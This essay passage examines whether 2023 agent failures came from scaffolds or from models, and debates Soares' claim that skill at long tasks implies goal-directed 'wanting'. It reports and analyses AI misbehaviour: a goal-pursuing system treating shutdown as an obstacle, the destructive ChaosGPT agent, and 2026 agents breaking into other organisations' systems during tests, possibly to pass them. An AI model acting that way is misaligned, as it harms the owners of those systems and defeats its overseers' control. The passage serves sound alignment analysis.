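Some writers in April 2023 thought the agents' poor results were only weak evidence against building agents from language models. Seth Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, used "agentized" to describe language models that a surrounding program enables to pursue goals flexibly. He admitted that the existing versions were limited and error-prone, but their programmers had written them in days. He expected the surrounding program to make the model much more capable by adding functions that human thought relies on, such as planning, reflection and a memory of past events.

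Herd described the loops as repeatedly checking their progress on the main goal. But BabyAGI's code contained no such check, and AutoGPT relied on whatever the model wrote in its reply. He therefore partly credited the programs with a function that someone still had to build.

He saw the location as an advantage because the agents took their goals and reasoned in English, so people could choose the goals and read the thoughts. He added that a starting goal could still be misinterpreted or "lost to recursive subgoals", which is close to what happened to Piltch's five tutorials.

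Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he then mentioned reports of useful market research. He attributed the poor results to how new the program was. He thought loops were "easy enough to fix" and that nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction. In his view, GPT-4 by itself had no goals and was not an agent, but a scaffold could make it one. He expected a period of tinkering to show which problems were hard for the model and which only needed better scaffolding.

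Mowshowitz also discussed an objection by the writer Sarah Constantin, who thought that programs like AutoGPT were at best weak imitations of real agents. In her view, a dangerous agent needs a model of cause and effect, and a goal that stays the same when its understanding of the world changes. Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked such a robust goal and said this might be a fatal weakness. But he expected that years of work on scaffolds could produce one about as robust as a person's.

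If the scaffold caused the failures, programmers should be able to get good results from GPT-4 within months. If the model caused them, the same kind of loop should start to work when a better model arrives. Mowshowitz made the second prediction, writing that versions with GPT-5 would be "much more robust, and a lot scarier".

The evidence favours the second prediction. SWE-agent's commands helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the model still failed to fix most of the software bugs. By GPT-5, the time horizon METR measured had grown about 60-fold, mostly with scaffolds no more elaborate than AutoGPT's. Loops were also harder to fix than Mowshowitz expected, because an agent that stops looping still has to complete the task.

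Mowshowitz correctly predicted that the first successful agents would be "less universal, less auto", with narrower goals, a known set of methods and more human checking. Nakajima took a step in that direction by giving BabyCatAGI a fixed task list.

Herd later reviewed his own forecast and concluded that progress had been slower than he expected. He gave two main reasons. The first was that step-by-step reasoning worked less well than he had assumed, because people rarely write out all their reasoning, so the training texts contained too little of it. Improving it took special training, as in OpenAI's o1. The second was that agents read web pages badly until they could process them as images, so developers spent their time working around failures. He added that the large companies had put more effort into better models than into better agents.

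The design that eventually worked kept the loop, the tools and the plain-English goal. The 2023 agents therefore had the outline of a workable design, but much of what Herd expected the scaffold to add came from training.

### Persistence as a kind of wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) argued that current AI systems' poor performance on long tasks and their showing little sign of wanting things were nearly the same fact. Soares therefore disagreed with how some observers had interpreted the evidence by late 2023. They had suggested that the old fear of AI systems with goals of their own might be mistaken, because language models did not seem to want anything.

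Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does without making any claim about its feelings or inner states. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would claim that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

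His argument runs as follows:

1. A long task in the real world involves surprises that no plan can list in advance.
2. To succeed anyway, a system must notice each obstacle, find a way past it and turn back towards the same target.
3. A system that turns back towards the same target whatever happens is one that wants that target, in the behaviourist sense.
4. So a system that becomes good at long tasks will also show more wanting.

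Soares also claimed, admittedly with even less argument, that the target need not be the one people trained or asked the system to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good food and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. A system that excels at removing obstacles might likewise be pursuing the wrong thing, and it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

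On this view, AutoGPT's loops and BabyAGI's wandering show that the systems wanted little. If the model caused those failures, models that get better at long tasks should also become more persistent. If the scaffold caused them, the same model should look far more persistent in a better scaffold. In that case, the wanting would belong to the whole system, and the model's weights might contain very little of it.

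Later agents support both versions. Newer models recover from mistakes more often and stay closer to the goal in their prompt. But the scaffold also affects how persistent the same model seems. In AgentBench's search for soap, GPT-4 kept going only because the game gave it no way to stop, whereas AutoGPT would have let it end the run. An observer applying Soares' test would have concluded that GPT-4 wanted its goal more in the game than in AutoGPT.

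*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a preliminary check of the link between persistence and ability, using simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, the set of software bugs, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits Soares' second step, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlations may reflect general ability.

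The results on goal-directedness fit Soares's view less well. Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between how capable their models were and how fully the models used their capabilities. This doesn't directly contradict Soares, because he counts results, which depend on both ability and its use, whereas their score factors out ability. Their tasks were also short. But the finding does suggest that a model's ability can vary separately from how fully the model uses it, at least in tasks involving five blocks on a table.

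### Whose goal is it?

Critics of Soares' post accepted most of his description but objected to his conclusions. A language model can answer how to achieve whatever goal the user names, and will adapt its answer to obstacles. If this counts as wanting, the user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. The classic arguments about dangerous AI depend on the AI having a goal that people can neither choose nor detect, and success at a long task doesn't by itself show that such a goal exists.

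Defenders replied that a goal is still a goal when somebody else has chosen it. In their view, whether people can see and control a system's goals is a separate question from whether it has them. They also pointed out that nobody can write a complete plan for a long task in advance, just as a chess program can't list all its moves before the game, so something has to respond to events as they happen.

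The critics replied that an ordinary program can ask the model at every step which action would best serve the goal, which is almost exactly how AutoGPT works. The whole system then pursues a long-term goal, although each model call only answers a question about the next command. Companies often work this way, with employees who do their own jobs and have no personal stake in the long-term plan. A harmless component can therefore be part of a system with a harmful goal, which is what ChaosGPT was meant to be.

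The goals of AutoGPT and BabyAGI were plainly in their prompts, but this arrangement depends on how developers train the model. If they reward it for the outcome of a whole task, its weights may come to encode a preference for outcomes as well as for good answers. One critic conceded that the reassuring picture would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from such training. Developers have moved in that direction since o1, so the 2023 agents are a poor guide to where later agents' goals are located.

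A review published with Soares' post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but not the gloomy conclusion. The reviewer argued that a system could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. People could also keep a person in the loop and never build systems that pursue distant goals alone. The reviewer thought the post ignored such replies and should not count as one of the year's best.

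The dispute was also hard to settle by prediction. One critic gave a 70% chance that AI systems would write novels by December 2025 that judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The two sides could have judged the novels, but they had no agreed way to judge how tool-like a system was.

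### Unauthorised actions in 2026

By 2026, agents from the leading laboratories could work for many hours without help. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A language model in a loop can therefore keep going past serious obstacles, including security barriers, which counts against the claim that such systems must lose their way after a few steps.

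Later models had much more training than GPT-4, some of it on long tasks with a reward at the end, and no scaffold could have given GPT-4 the results of that training. Their persistence therefore does not show that GPT-4 was equally persistent in 2023 and that AutoGPT suppressed it. ChaosGPT had an explicit and terrible goal in every prompt and was harmless because it lacked the ability to carry it out, so the failures of 2023 do not show that the earlier agents were safe because they had no goals.

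The break-ins also leave it unclear whether the agent's goal was in its prompt or learned in training. An agent prompted to pass a test might break into a computer solely to pass it. An agent rewarded for high scores in training might do the same even if its prompt called for honest work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to repeat the run with a different goal in the prompt, or with no score to gain, and see whether the agent still broke in.
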